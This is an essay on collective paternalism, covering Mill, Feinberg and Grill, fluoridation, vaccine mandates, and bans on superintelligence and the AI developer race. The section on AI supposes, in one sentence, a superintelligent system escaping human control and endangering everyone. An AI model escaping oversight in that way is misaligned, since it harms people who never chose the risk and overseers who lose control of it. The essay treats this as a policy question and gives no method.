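# Collective paternalism: restricting whole societies for their own protection, from alcohol prohibition to proposed bans on advanced AI

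## What paternalism means for one person and for a population

Paternalism means interfering with someone against their will for their own good. A nurse who forces medicine on a patient who refuses it acts paternalistically, and many philosophers would say the same of a state that fines drivers for not wearing seat belts. The term comes from *pater*, Latin for father. According to Grill's encyclopedia article *Paternalism* (2012), it came into use in the late nineteenth century, mostly to describe the more or less calculated kindness of kings to subjects, factory owners to workers and slaveholders to slaves. Moral philosophers now use it for benevolent restraint by anyone.

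Most philosophical writing on paternalism pictures one person restraining another, but governments act on whole populations. They have added fluoride to drinking water and outlawed alcohol, and campaigners now want them to prohibit superintelligence, an AI system that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Collective paternalism is the restriction of a whole population for its own good, against the will of some or all of its members. A ban on advanced AI may not be an instance, because its purpose could be to protect third parties (people affected by a choice they neither made nor agreed to), to get rival developers out of a race that none of them likes, or to let a society bind itself in advance. Distinguishing these purposes requires concepts that philosophers developed for the one-person case, with some revisions.

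### Mill's harm principle and the people outside it

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill shaped the debate with *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that society may use power over a competent adult against their will only to prevent harm to others. Later writers call this rule the harm principle. Mill wrote that a man's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him, whether by law or by the pressure of public opinion. Friends and officials may still reason with him, plead with him or warn him.

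The rule protects self-regarding conduct, meaning conduct that affects only the person who acts, or affects others only with their free, voluntary and undeceived consent. Mill knew that hardly anything a person does leaves everyone else unaffected. A drunkard, for example, grieves his family and sets a bad example. So Mill asked whether an act did definite damage or broke a duty to a particular person. He would not punish a man simply for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. Cohen-Almagor, in *Between Autonomy and State Regulation*, a study of how Mill applied his own rule, wonders whether the line is worth drawing. That doubt grows with scale, because one man's drinking may affect a household, while a technology that a whole country adopts affects everybody in it, including those who don't use it.

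Mill based the rule on usefulness, not abstract right. He argued that adults usually know their own circumstances better than any official can, care more about the outcome, and develop judgement by using it. He also thought that when the public interferes in private life, it mostly gets things wrong, because a majority deciding how other people should live is no longer judging its own interests. He did not think elections solved this problem, because what democrats call self-government is really the government "of each by all the rest", and the people who hold power are not always the ones subject to it.

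Mill excluded children from the rule, because they need protection from their own actions as well as other people's. He also excluded entire peoples in "backward states of society", in which he thought the race itself could count as under age. "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", he wrote, so long as the ruler aimed at their improvement and actually brought it about. In his view, until a people could improve through free and equal discussion, it could only hope for a ruler like Akbar, the Mughal emperor, or Charlemagne. Mill believed that every nation his readers had to deal with had passed that point long ago.

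This exception for "backward" peoples is itself collective paternalism, because a ruler restrains a people against its will for that people's good. Mill justifies it by likening a people to a child, but the comparison fails because the people in question are largely adults. The exception also leaves the ruler to decide when his subjects have grown up, and he has his own reasons for deciding late. Everything Mill says about the bad judgement of people who manage other people's lives applies to the despot too, probably with more force.

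Cohen-Almagor finds many further departures, including compulsory schooling, limits on early marriage and on having children, and discouragement of divorce by mutual consent, and he calls the result Mill's "elastic paternalism". Some of these are consistent with the harm principle. For example, Mill wants the state to make parents educate their children, which compels the parents for the children's benefit. His position on contracts in which a person sells himself into slavery is harder to reconcile with the principle. Mill would not have the law enforce them, because the seller gives up the freedom that is the reason for respecting his choices. He thought this reasoning applied far beyond slavery, though the needs of ordinary life limit it.

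### The unsafe bridge

Mill allowed force even toward a competent adult in one situation, when someone starts across a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him. A policeman or a passer-by may then grab him and turn him back. Mill argued that this does not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants, and he does not want to fall into the river. But if the danger is only possible and not certain, Mill thought that only the traveller can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others may warn him but must then let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think. In a variant in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the man speaks only Japanese and the bystanders cannot make him understand.

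The American philosopher Joel Feinberg built a theory on cases like this in *Harm to Self* (1986), which Grill calls arguably the most influential modern work on the subject. Soft paternalism, the kind Feinberg accepted, means interfering only with choices that are uninformed, incompetent or otherwise not fully voluntary. Hard paternalism means interfering for a person's own good even when the choice is informed and voluntary. A soft paternalist would stop a man who does not know the bridge is rotten, but not one who knows and wants to cross anyway. In an earlier essay, quoted in Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), Feinberg let the state prevent harmful self-regarding conduct only if it is "substantially nonvoluntary", or if temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* summarises the later theory as holding that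 a harm someone voluntarily accepts is never a good reason for a criminal ban to protect that person.

The distinction between soft and hard paternalism depends on what counts as a voluntary choice. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought Mill too hopeful about how well people judge their own interests, and Grill lists the obstacles Hart had in mind: inattention to consequences, passing desires, inner compulsion, and subtle manipulation by others. If a choice must be free of all these to count as voluntary, few choices will qualify, and a soft paternalist could interfere almost as often as a hard one. *Hard and Soft Paternalism* (2018) examines Feinberg's way of drawing the line and several alternatives. Soft paternalism may also be less harmless than its defenders assume.

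Paternalism toward a population raises two further problems. First, suppose a thousand people use the bridge every day and only some of them know its condition. A barrier across the road is then soft paternalism toward those who don't know and hard paternalism toward those who do. Second, Mill's remedy, to warn people and then let each decide, assumes that each can cross alone. If the whole town has to cross together or not at all, those who want to cross and those who don't cannot both have their way, even after everyone has been warned.

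### One law and many people

Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, divides paternalism into three components, which are an interference, a benevolent reason for it, and a lack of consent. A surgeon who removes an organ with the patient's consent is not acting paternalistically. Neither is an employer who searches his workers' bags for stolen goods, because his reason is not benevolent.

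A rule that covers a group can meet all the conditions for paternalism toward some members and only some of them toward others. A speed limit is paternalistic toward a driver who hates it, because it interferes with him partly for his own safety. It also protects a pedestrian who never drives. Lawmakers may have meant to help her, and she may object to the limit, but it does not interfere with her, so it is not paternalistic toward her. Product safety rules stop every buyer from purchasing the dangerous model and make every buyer safer, yet most buyers are glad of the rules. Grill's example of an exception is a libertarian who wants to buy a chainsaw and resents the state's help. The state is paternalistic toward him, but not toward the customers who are glad of the rule.

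A paternalistic restriction can also fail to benefit some of the people it restricts. If someone removes the cigarettes from a shared house to help a habitual smoker, a housemate who enjoys one occasionally loses that pleasure and gains nothing. Grill calls this loss a sort of collateral damage.

Feinberg considered judging a measure separately for each person in this way, but dismissed it as "an unnecessary relativizing of the concept". Several philosophers preferred to judge the measure as a whole. On the willing majority view, for instance, a restriction for a group's benefit is not paternalistic if most of the group consents. Grill's approach seems better when members of a group are in different positions, as they nearly always are, because a single verdict on a measure such as the speed limit would have to leave out either the pedestrian or the angry driver.

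Grill adds a further requirement, which matters a good deal when a law restrains many people at once. The benefit to a person has to come through the interference with that same person. Suppose three men are in a bar, and the first wants to hit the second, the second wants to hit the third, and the third wants to hit the first. A bystander keeps them apart. Each man is frustrated but safer, and each may well complain. Grill denies that this is paternalism, because each man benefits from the restraint on the man who wanted to hit him, not from the restraint on himself. By contrast, a bystander who separates two rival football supporters who have agreed to fight overrules each man about his own safety. Both want the fight, including the risk, since taking the risk is part of what they are proud of.

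By the same test, Grill thinks a law against assault is paternalistic if everybody in a society opposes it because they are committed to looking after themselves. If they oppose it because they want the chance to hit people, the law is ordinary protection.

Product bans usually apply to the seller, but Mill said that such laws, including the Maine Law against selling alcohol, infringe the buyer's liberty, and Grill agrees. If a sales ban left buyers entirely free, it would interfere with one person to protect another, and so would not be paternalistic.

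### Paternalistic actions or paternalistic reasons

Most philosophers apply the label "paternalistic" to actions, and by extension to laws and policies. On this view, whether a law is paternalistic depends on why people passed it. Motives can be hard to determine even when one person acts alone. A man who forces his sister into rehab may act out of love for her but justify it by pointing to her children, or act for the children but say it is for her. Drunk-driving laws also serve mixed purposes, since they protect both the driver and anyone he might hit. Philosophers have variously proposed that an action is paternalistic if benevolence toward the restrained person is its only reason, its main reason, or any part of its reason.

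Choosing between these tests is harder when a parliament passes the law. Grill points out that hundreds of members may vote for the same intrusive law for different reasons, some to help the people it restrains, some to help others or the environment, and some out of party loyalty or to advance their careers. If benevolence must be the only reason, one member voting for career reasons is enough to stop the law from counting as paternalistic, whereas if any benevolent motive is enough, one benevolent member makes it paternalistic. A test of the main reason needs a way to combine all the members' motives, either by counting members or by weighing how strongly each one felt, and Grill observes that nobody has worked this out.

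The legal philosopher Douglas Husak noticed this problem. He also noted that lawmakers' motives are hard to know, and that people's reasons for keeping a law can change over the decades. He suggested judging whether a law is paternalistic by its best rationale, whatever lawmakers intended. But if Mill was right that a person's own good is never a sound reason for compulsion, then the best rationale for a law would never be the benevolent one. No law could then count as paternalistic, including the laws Mill was complaining about.

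Grill himself favours a reason-focused view, in which paternalism lies in the pairing of a particular reason with a particular interference. A member who votes for a drug law to save addicts from themselves has a paternalistic reason, while a member who votes for it to protect their families does not. This view gives up a simple yes or no, and Grill admits that in complex cases the answer to "is this paternalism?" becomes very long. But it fits Mill's objection, since he rejected a person's own good as a *warrant* for interference and did not list forbidden laws. It also suggests that anyone judging a ban can set aside the reasons that concern only the good of the unwilling people it restrains, and see whether the remaining reasons could justify the ban alone, as they easily could for a drunk-driving law.

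Sorting reasons in this way does not settle how much weight the benevolent ones should carry. *Paternalism and Exclusion* (2024) argues against the idea that some feature of a person's situation morally rules out acting for their well-being. It argues that this idea is hard to reconcile with the mainstream position that a large enough benefit may outweigh the wrong of paternalism.

### Three objections, and millions of strangers

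*What is wrong with anti-paternalism?* (Sládeček, 2024) discusses three standard objections to paternalism: that people are the best judges of their own good, that interference violates their autonomy, and that it insults them by denying their standing as equals. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong finds the first two inadequate and relies on the third. Sládeček thinks Quong rejects them too quickly, because a person's own judgement should be decisive in particular situations, and a defender of autonomy can tolerate weak interventions of strictly limited scope without abandoning the principle.

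Scale affects the three complaints differently. A legislature knows almost nothing about any one of the people it restrains, and Mill worried that it must act on general presumptions and would misapply them to individual lives. On matters where people differ, such as how they like to spend an evening or how much danger they enjoy, the complaint about judgement gets stronger as the population grows. On a technical fact that is the same for everyone, like the strength of a chainsaw guard, the ordinary buyer has no private knowledge that the inspector lacks. But knowing how likely an accident is gives the inspector no special standing to judge how much risk is worth running for what gain.

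The objection that paternalism violates autonomy applies almost as well to millions of people as to one when each could have chosen separately, as with the chainsaw, and it grows with the number of people who object. It is harder to apply when the risk is shared, because letting the daring take the risk imposes it on the cautious. Autonomy protects choices within a person's own legitimate sphere, and Grill, in the encyclopedia article, calls defining that sphere "largely an unsolved puzzle".

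The objection that paternalism is insulting changes most when it is applied to a population instead of one person. Quong argues that a paternalist treats an adult as unable to pursue their own good effectively, and so demeans someone entitled to the status of a free and equal citizen. He thinks this is worse when a state does it than when a friend does. A friend who offers you fifty dollars to visit a nature park knows you, while a state that subsidises the park treats everyone as unable to enjoy nature without a financial incentive.

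Turner (2023), in *Paternalism at a distance*, rejects almost every step of this argument. Turner argues that equal moral status doesn't imply equal skill at running one's life, so noticing that somebody chooses badly doesn't deny that status. It can also hardly be wrong to hold a belief that the evidence supports. A paternalistic policy can damage social status, meaning how neighbours see people whom the state treats as needing help, but that depends on the society, and people can change it. Quong also finds it insulting that the paternalist thinks he manages his own affairs better than you manage yours. Turner replies that this comparison makes no sense for a state, which has no such affairs and "doesn't drink Coke or wear seatbelts". Its officials could think themselves superior, but nothing in a seat-belt law, which applies to them too, requires them to.

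Turner reverses Quong's park example. It would be eccentric for a stranger to post free park tickets through letterboxes at random because she thinks people in general neglect nature. It would be much more offensive if her note said that she knows you and has noticed that *you* neglect it, and her detailed knowledge is the reason. A general law does not name or judge anyone in particular, so Turner concludes that distance gives the state an advantage over a friend.

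The argument is persuasive within limits, some of which Turner concedes. He grants that many who govern do despise the governed, and says the advantage holds only if a government convinces its citizens that it does not despise them. He leaves the complaints about judgement and autonomy unanswered, so they still count against an ignorant or incompetent state, however respectful it is. The argument also depends on the law being general, because a law aimed at one district or ethnic group shows the neighbours whom the lawmakers think incapable. Midtgaard and Pedersen (2024) argue in *Paternalistic Discrimination* that when social groups face different risks, a government must choose between protecting everyone equally and equally respecting everyone's power over their own good. Turner's reply to the comparison seems weaker when one state restrains another. States do have affairs of their own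 to manage, and a government that steps in to save a foreign people from its own choices is claiming, as Mill's despot did openly, to manage them better.

Labels such as "paternalistic law" hide most of these differences. Four questions bring them out, and they apply equally to a village and to the whole of humanity:

1. Whom does the measure restrict? The answer has to include people who lose an option without ever meeting the police, like the buyers under a sales ban.
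2. For whose good? Here it matters whether people gain from the restraint on themselves or, like the three men in the bar, from the restraint on somebody else.
3. Against whose will? Some will welcome the measure, some will object with full knowledge of the risk, and others will object because they have misunderstood it.
4. Who decided? It may have been the restricted people themselves, a majority of their neighbours, or an outside power that answered to none of them.

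## Water fluoridation and vaccination

When a town adds fluoride to its tap water, it decides for everybody, because every house on the same main gets the same water. Fluoride is a mineral that helps tooth enamel resist decay. Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first city to add it in 1945, and water suppliers in several countries have since added small amounts. Residents who don't want fluoride can buy bottled water or fit a reverse-osmosis filter (an ordinary carbon jug filter removes very little). Both cost money, and residents who use them will still swallow tap water in restaurant soup or a colleague's coffee. In practice, almost nobody in the town avoids it. People who want fluoride but live in a town without it can get it much more easily, by buying toothpaste.

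Fluoride toothpaste is probably why the benefit of water fluoridation has shrunk. In October 2024 Cochrane, an international network that pools medical evidence, published a review that separated older studies from newer ones. In studies from 1975 or earlier, before fluoride toothpaste was common, fluoridation spared each child about two decayed, missing or filled baby teeth. In later studies the gain was about a quarter of a tooth (0.24), with a confidence interval from just below zero to about half a tooth, so the true effect could be nil. The share of children with no decay in their baby teeth rose by about four percentage points, again with an interval that included zero. The later evidence came from two non-randomised studies of about 2,900 children, and the reviewers rated it as low in certainty.

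Calgary, Canada, stopped fluoridating its water in 2011. Lindsay McLaren and colleagues later compared its second-grade children with those in Edmonton, which had continued. About 65 percent of the Calgary children had decay in their baby teeth, against about 55 percent in Edmonton. The cities may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't settle the size of the effect. Calgary's residents voted in 2021 to bring fluoride back, and the city restarted in 2025.

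Fluoridation is close to a pure case of collective paternalism, because it reaches everyone on the water supply and is meant to protect their own teeth. One person's cavities don't cause another's, so the main benefit to third parties is lower shared dental bills. Children probably gain most, and Mill did not apply his rule against paternalism to them, but the same water goes to adults. Adults who already brush twice a day with fluoride toothpaste need it less but get it anyway. Some objectors understand the evidence and dislike having the decision made for them. Others fear that fluoride harms their children's brains. The US National Toxicology Program concluded in 2024, with moderate confidence, that fluoride above 1.5 milligrams per litre is associated with lower IQ in children, but it had too little data to judge the 0.7 milligrams per litre that American suppliers aim for.

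In March 2025 Utah became the first US state to ban fluoridation, and Florida followed in May. Florida's law bars additives unrelated to water quality, without naming fluoride, and the governor, Ron DeSantis, called fluoridation forced medication. Utah's law also lets pharmacists prescribe fluoride supplements. Both laws spare people who don't want fluoride in their water, but they take the decision away from towns. Voters in Salt Lake County had approved fluoridation in 2000, and the state legislature overruled them. If a majority's agreement is enough to make a policy non-paternalistic, the county's fluoridation was not paternalistic when the legislature banned it.

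### When most people are willing

Several philosophers thought that a majority's consent could keep a measure from being paternalistic. Richard Arneson in 1980, Gerald Dworkin in 1983 and Joel Feinberg in 1986 each discussed measures such as fluoridation and the prohibition of duelling, which most people favour and which governments adopt for the sake of that majority. Grill states this "willing majority view" for measures that interfere with and benefit every member of a group. On this view, if the reason for a measure is to benefit the majority, their consent keeps it from being paternalistic, though it may still be unfair to those who refused.

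The view is partly right. A water company can't pipe fluoride only to the people who want it, so a town that refuses fluoride for the sake of the minority imposes unfluoridated water on the majority. But calling the measure unfair instead of paternalistic does not give the minority any more say over their water, and Grill also thinks the test is badly designed.

One of Grill's objections to the willing majority view is that its 50 percent line is arbitrary. If 51 percent of a town vote for fluoride, the view implies that nobody has been treated paternalistically. If two percent of the voters had changed their minds and the council had gone ahead anyway, the policy would count as paternalistic, although nothing would have changed for a household that had objected all along. A headcount also ignores how much each person gains. Grill imagines a ban on a rare and dangerous drug. Most people would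 almost certainly never have come across the drug, and they welcome the ban because it slightly reduces their tiny risk. A small minority would very likely have taken it and come to harm, and they oppose the ban. Nearly all the benefit goes to people who don't want it, yet on the willing majority view the ban is not paternalistic.

His other complaint is that defenders of the view tend to assume people vote for a restriction because they want it for themselves. Voters may instead want it for others, whom they regard as failing to look after themselves. A comfortable family that already brushes with fluoride toothpaste may well vote for fluoridated water for the sake of other people's children or other adults. When they vote with other adults in mind, voters are using their own consent to restrain their neighbours, and a larger majority seems to make this worse. Counting only self-interested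 votes would help a little, but many votes have mixed motives. Grill also points to the opposite sort of altruist, who withholds consent to protect the liberty of neighbours who, in the altruist's opinion, value it too little.

Some people do seem to want restraint for themselves. Clareta Treger found that people prefer coercive policies to nudges (mild steering that leaves the choice open) when the aim is to protect their own health and safety, according to The Loop's *The public wants the government to protect them from themselves*. So willing majorities probably exist, and not all of them are meddling in other people's lives. But their willingness doesn't replace the consent of someone who refuses. Restricting that person requires a different kind of justification, and vaccination offers one.

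### Herd immunity

A vaccine against an infectious disease protects the person who receives it and makes that person less likely to infect others. When enough people are immune, outbreaks fade early and even the unvaccinated are well protected, an effect called herd immunity (Pierik and Verweij 2026, *Précis of Inducing Immunity?*).

The share of people who must be immune to stop an outbreak depends on how contagious the disease is. R0 is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If a fraction *p* of the population is immune, one case infects R0 × (1 − *p*) others on average. The outbreak shrinks once this number falls below one, which happens when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/R0. For measles, textbooks often give an R0 of 12 to 18. At an R0 of 15, the threshold is 1 − 1/15, or about 93 percent. Since two doses of the vaccine protect about 97 percent of recipients,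 roughly 96 percent of people would have to be vaccinated. For a disease with an R0 of 4, the immunity threshold is only 75 percent.

The formula for the herd immunity threshold assumes that people mix at random. People who refuse vaccines often live near one another and send their children to the same schools, so measles can spread in one district of a country whose average vaccination rate looks safe. The formula also assumes that immunity blocks infection and lasts. Influenza and COVID-19 keep circulating at some level, and vaccination against them mostly reduces the harm they cause.

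Thomsen (2018), in *Beneficence, Paternalism, and the Parental Prerogative*, cites an estimate that measles vaccination prevented 17.1 million deaths worldwide between 2000 and 2014. Governments worried about falling vaccination coverage sometimes introduce mandates, which deny certain goods and services, such as school places, to people who refuse vaccination for themselves or their children.

*Vaccination, Risks, and Freedom* separates two grounds for coercive vaccination: protecting vulnerable people through herd immunity, and protecting the person vaccinated. Which ground applies depends on the disease. Tetanus comes from bacteria in soil and doesn't pass between people, so a tetanus mandate for adults could only protect those vaccinated. By contrast, *The (Un)fairness of Vaccination Freeriding* mentions proposals to vaccinate schoolchildren against influenza mainly to benefit the elderly,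 and programmes that vaccinate boys against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus, mainly to protect girls from cervical cancer. Both grounds apply to measles, since each injection protects the child and the child's contacts.

When the state requires childhood vaccines, it usually coerces a parent to protect the child. Thomsen argues that the paternalism objection does not apply here. *Vaccinating for Whom?* uses "paternalistic vaccination" in another sense, for any case in which one person decides that another should be vaccinated mainly for the other's own protection. An ordinary parent at a clinic is a paternalist by that definition. Few people would object to that, and the hard case is a competent adult who refuses vaccination.

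### Two kinds of paternalism toward an adult who refuses

Defenders of vaccine mandates usually argue that mandates are not paternalistic because people who refuse vaccination endanger others. *Collective Paternalism and Vaccination Programs* (Lippert-Rasmussen, Hvid and colleagues, 2026) instead accepts that nudges toward vaccination and coercive measures, such as keeping unvaccinated people out of public spaces, can be paternalistic, but argues that this is a weaker objection than people assume. It distinguishes individual from collective paternalism, and argues that vaccination programmes involve only the collective kind in a range of circumstances, and that collective paternalism is not wrong for the reasons that arguably make individual paternalism wrong.

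Collective paternalism here means something narrower than restricting a whole population. If vaccination programmes are collective paternalism only in some circumstances, a programme could cover an entire country and still be individual paternalism, so the number of people covered can't be what separates the two kinds. One natural way to separate them, which may not be the one Lippert-Rasmussen and colleagues use, is by how the benefit comes about. A tetanus mandate would be individual paternalism applied to millions of people, since each person's protection comes from their own injection. A measles mandate would be collective so far as its purpose is herd immunity, which people can only produce together.

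Drawing the distinction this way weakens the usual objections. An adult may be the best judge of her own affairs, but her risk of measles depends on what thousands of strangers do, and she has no special knowledge of that. Her autonomy covers choices within her own sphere, and no individual's sphere includes the level of infection in a city. The state also doesn't insult her by assuming that people left to themselves may fall short of the threshold, because sensible people can fail to achieve something that requires nearly everyone to take part.

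But the same feature makes it doubtful that the measure is paternalistic at all. On Grill's account, a person is treated paternalistically only if she benefits from the interference with herself, and her herd immunity comes almost entirely from other people's vaccinations. So a measles mandate seems to be individual paternalism where her own injection protects her, and not paternalism where other people's injections do. Collective paternalism needs a case between these two.

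Collective paternalism may exist where people refuse protection as a group. A close religious community of adults who know what measles does might, for example, reject the vaccine together and accept the outbreaks among themselves. They resemble Grill's self-reliant people, who object even to a law against assault. A government that vaccinated them for their common good would overrule a shared and informed choice, so the objections about judgement and autonomy would apply to the community as they do to an individual. The argument of Lippert-Rasmussen and colleagues seems most convincing for a scattered population that wants protection and can't organise it, and least convincing for a group that has organised itself and doesn't want it.

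### One refusal among many

Vaccine mandates would not need a paternalistic justification if each refusal harmed other people. Pierik and Verweij defend mandates partly on this ground, saying that refusal undermines the collective effort to maintain herd immunity. In *Herd Immunity and the Harm Principle* (2026), Justin Bernstein replies that they shift between two versions of Mill's harm principle. The narrow version lets the state stop actions that are themselves harmful, such as drunk driving. The broad version lets it restrict liberty to prevent a harmful state of affairs, even if no single action causes the harm.

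Bernstein argues that the narrow version fails because one refusal in a large population makes no meaningful difference to whether herd immunity holds. He contrasts a single refuser with someone who harms a village by taking a sledgehammer every night to the well it is building.

Pierik and Verweij foresaw this objection and gave several replies. They say that refusers are numerous enough to keep coverage too low. That is true of the group, but it doesn't show that any one refuser makes a difference. They also say that nobody else can make up for the gap a refuser leaves. Bernstein answers with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a thousand torturers each press a button that adds a negligible amount of current to a shock that is agonising in total. If each button worked only with one torturer's thumbprint, nobody could replace him, but his contribution would still be negligible.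 Pierik and Verweij's last reply is that refusal sets a bad example to hesitant parents. Most people influence too few others for that to matter, and harm by bad example belongs to the broad version anyway.

The fact that each refusal does negligible harm may not settle the question. If a million tiny contributions together cause deaths, a method of counting that finds no harm in any of them is flawed. Jessica Flanigan compares refusing vaccination to firing a rifle into the air on a busy holiday, which is plainly wrong even though the chance of killing somebody is tiny. In *Kantian political philosophy, coercion, and public health*, van Dijk and Bernstein (2025) reply that driving also imposes a small risk of death and is not banned for that reason. They add that a bullet is dangerous by itself, while a refusal is dangerous only if many others refuse too. This second reply is less persuasive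 where coverage has already fallen, because an unvaccinated person with measles is then a direct danger to a baby sitting nearby. Bernstein limits his argument to harm that works through herd immunity.

The broad version does justify mandates, but Bernstein thinks it justifies too much. Conservatives have used similar arguments against same-sex relationships, which they said caused social decay. Supporters of motorcycle helmet laws pointed to the medical costs that everyone else pays. If the state may act against any conduct that causes a loss in aggregate, people with paternalist aims have a strong incentive to present them as preventing collective harm. He would rather base the case for mandates on liberal theories of justice.

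### Freedom to go outside

The Kantian account, which Bernstein wrote with Remco van Dijk the year before, avoids the puzzle about small contributions by starting from a view of freedom that draws on the work of the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. On this view, freedom is independence, meaning that no other person's choice decides what purposes you may pursue. Coercion is normally wrong because it subjects one person to another's choice, but it is rightful when it removes such subjection, as when a victim uses force to escape a kidnapper. The state may also make everyone contribute to the conditions of equal freedom, regardless of how much good each contribution does. For example, people must pay taxes for roads even if their own payment makes no noticeable difference.

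van Dijk and Bernstein apply this to people who can't safely be vaccinated, are too young, have weak immune systems or got a vaccine that didn't work. Among enough refusers, such people can't go to a shop or a workplace without serious risk. Suppose a group of drivers insisted on taking tanks onto the public road. Other motorists could still drive, but the potholes would wreck their cars and injure some of them, so the state could keep the tanks off. In another of their examples, a landowner's plot is surrounded by other people's land, and he can visit a friend only if a neighbour lets him through. Even if the neighbour always agrees, the landowner depends on the neighbour's choice, which is why there have to be public roads. Vulnerable people surrounded by refusers depend on them in the same way, and may end up relying on the kindness of whoever brings their groceries.

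Some people refuse vaccination on the grounds that their bodies are their own. Van Dijk and Bernstein reply that bodily rights have no fixed limits until the law sets them. They argue that only a public authority can settle for everyone how close a stranger's fist may come before you may defend yourself, and that it can likewise settle whose bodily rights give way when one person's infection threatens another. They admit that this alone doesn't justify a mandate, because it shows only that somebody has to set the limits, and a legislature could set them in the refusers' favour.

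Their argument assumes an effective vaccine, a dangerous disease, achievable herd immunity and a mandate that works, with measles and polio as the models. Where those assumptions hold, it is the stronger answer to someone who refuses vaccination, because it rests on other people being unable to leave home safely, whereas Lippert-Rasmussen and colleagues appeal to the common good, including the refuser's own. But the argument doesn't carry over to fluoride. One person's unprotected teeth don't keep anyone else indoors, so on this reasoning it is hard to see what would entitle a town to treat that person's water.

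### Large benefits made of small ones

Fluoridation and vaccination are also hard to promote to individuals because each person gains little, even when the community gains a lot. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described this in 1981 as the prevention paradox, noting that in Britain several hundred children had to be immunised against diphtheria to save one life. The same applies to any small risk shared by many people. Suppose 100,000 people each have a 2 percent risk of a disease and 900,000 each have a 0.5 percent risk. The first group produces 2,000 cases and the second 4,500. If a measure halves everyone's risk, most of the cases it prevents are in the second group, where each person had little reason to take part.

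This helps to explain why governments adopt measures that don't wait for individual decisions, but it is also a reason to object to them. A person who refuses to accept a definite nuisance for a 0.25 percent reduction in risk isn't being irrational. Side effects strengthen the objection, because once herd immunity exists, a compulsory injection exposes someone to a small risk that she didn't accept, for little benefit to anybody.

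In 2007 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, proposed an "intervention ladder" for weighing such measures. The bottom rung is to do nothing or only monitor the situation. Above it come giving information, enabling choice, changing the default, offering incentives, imposing disincentives, restricting choice and, at the top, eliminating choice. Higher rungs need stronger justification. For vaccines, the measures would range from leaflets, through appointments that people must cancel if they don't want them, to fines, exclusion from school and physical compulsion. Fluoridation belongs near the top for anyone who can't afford a filter, although most people never notice it. The Council favoured democratic decisions on fluoride at local and regional level, an approach Utah and Florida have now ruled out.

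The ladder measures only what the state does to people. An immunocompromised man who stays at home for a winter because his neighbours refused a vaccine has lost a good deal of liberty, even though the state is on the bottom rung. An essay collection from the Faculty of Public Health, a British professional body, takes up the philosopher James Wilson's argument that public health measures are necessary to protect people's rights and do not merely interfere with them. If so, a state that neglects these measures could be negligent.

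### From public health to AI

As with a public water supply, nobody can opt out of advanced AI alone. A superintelligent system that escaped human control would endanger people who had never used it as well as those who built it. People who disagreed with the decision would also have fewer alternatives than they do with fluoride. Residents can buy bottled water to avoid fluoride or toothpaste to get it. Someone who fears superintelligence would have nowhere to go if developers built it, and someone who hopes it will cure her disease would have no private substitute if governments banned it. Either decision binds people who disagree, so a ban's overriding some people's will can't settle the matter. For the reasons Grill gives, majority support for a ban can't settle it either.

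In one respect the case for restriction is easier to make for AI than for vaccines. Bernstein's objection depends on a single refusal making little difference, but a handful of companies do most of the work on the most capable AI systems. If that work is as dangerous as its critics believe, one leading company's decision to go ahead may make a real difference to everyone's risk. The company would be more like the person with the sledgehammer than like one hesitant parent, and even the narrow reading of Mill's rule would cover it. The Kantian worry about depending on a neighbour's permission also applies, since billions of people would be relying on a few developers' good judgement. But so does Bernstein's warning about relabelling, because people who simply dislike what AI does to other adults' habits or taste could present that dislike as concern about collective harm.

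The comparison with advanced AI breaks down over evidence. Health officials can estimate the risk from measles because millions of people have caught it. No superintelligence has ever existed, so estimates of the danger rest on argument, expert judgement and tests of weaker systems. Rose's arithmetic doesn't transfer either, because it adds up many separate small risks. Several hundred children were vaccinated for each life saved, and the death rate showed that vaccination had worked. Human extinction would be a single event affecting everyone. If a ban prevented it, the ban would have saved everyone, but people might be unable to tell this from a case in which there had been no danger.

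Superintelligence cannot be tested in a controlled trial, for much the same reason. It would affect the whole world, leaving no population for comparison. Vaccines can be tested in randomised trials before a government requires them. Fluoridation has at least had comparison towns, beginning with Muskegon, which went without fluoride while researchers monitored children's teeth there and in neighbouring Grand Rapids, where the water was fluoridated. Researchers can also compare existing AI systems, and countries can compare rules for using them.

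Calgary could stop fluoridating, see what happened and start again, but some children's teeth decayed as a result. A ban on superintelligence could also be repealed, though too late for people who died waiting for a treatment that a superintelligence would have found. Building a superintelligence might be irreversible. The intervention ladder doesn't account for this difference, because it ranks measures by how much they restrict people, on the assumption that a government can start with the least restrictive measures and adopt stricter ones later if things go badly.

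## Hockey helmets, duelling and the race between AI developers

Many people who build advanced AI say they want the whole industry to slow down, but that their own company can't do so while its rivals carry on. Economists call this situation a coordination failure, in which each party's best separate choice leads to a result they all consider worse than one they could reach together. If the developers mean what they say, a law that slowed every company would help them do what they already want. A law that ends a coordination failure restricts people for their own benefit, but it need not be paternalistic, because the people it restricts may welcome it.

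### Helmets, working hours and duels

In 1969 an opponent's stick fractured the skull of Teddy Green, who played ice hockey for the Boston Bruins. *Newsweek* then looked into why most professionals still played without helmets, and the American economist Thomas Schelling (1973) opened *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with its findings. Some players were vain, many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared that opponents would laugh at them. One player admitted that it was foolish not to wear a helmet but said he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, they would all wear them and nobody would mind. Another player, Don Awrey, said after seeing Green's injury that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anyone said, but Schelling noted that television viewers could see he didn't.

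That is one man's account of his colleagues' views, and a secret ballot would test it much better. According to the Taipei Times (2005), which takes the example from Schelling's later book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), players who vote in secret almost always favour a helmet rule. The National Hockey League adopted one in 1979, but only for newcomers. Players already under contract could sign a waiver and keep playing without a helmet, and the last to do so retired in 1997.

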